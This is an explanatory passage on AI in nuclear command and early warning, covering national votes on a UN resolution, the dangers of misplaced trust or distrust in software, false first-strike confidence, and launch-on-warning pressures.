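Safeguards that slow analysis or keep software out have risks too. France, Britain and the United States opposed the UN resolution because it did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, according to RSIS. Nuclear-armed states have an interest in avoiding limits, but some countries without nuclear weapons made a similar point. Switzerland voted for the resolution but said it could have paid more attention to how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities.

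Leaders who lack analysis base their judgments on what they already believe about the enemy or what is on television. By Mike Pompeo's account, American diplomats needed hours to calm suspicions in February 2019. Reliable evidence that no warheads were moving could have settled those suspicions within minutes. Distrust of software could also do harm if a crew ignored a true alarm or waited for a second confirmation until it was too late to fire an interceptor.

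Better analysis can also make a country more willing to attack. Pakistan warned that AI-assisted reconnaissance could give a state false confidence that it could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. SIPRI adds that a nuclear-armed state might respond to such pressures by planning to launch on warning, before any missile lands. That would leave people no time to discover that a warning was false.

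Speed matters much more for defence than for retaliation. An interceptor launched a minute late is useless, but a nuclear reply would be just as destructive an hour later, as long as some weapons and someone who can order their use survive. Backup communications and a clear line of succession could make leaders more willing to wait, even if their software did not improve.
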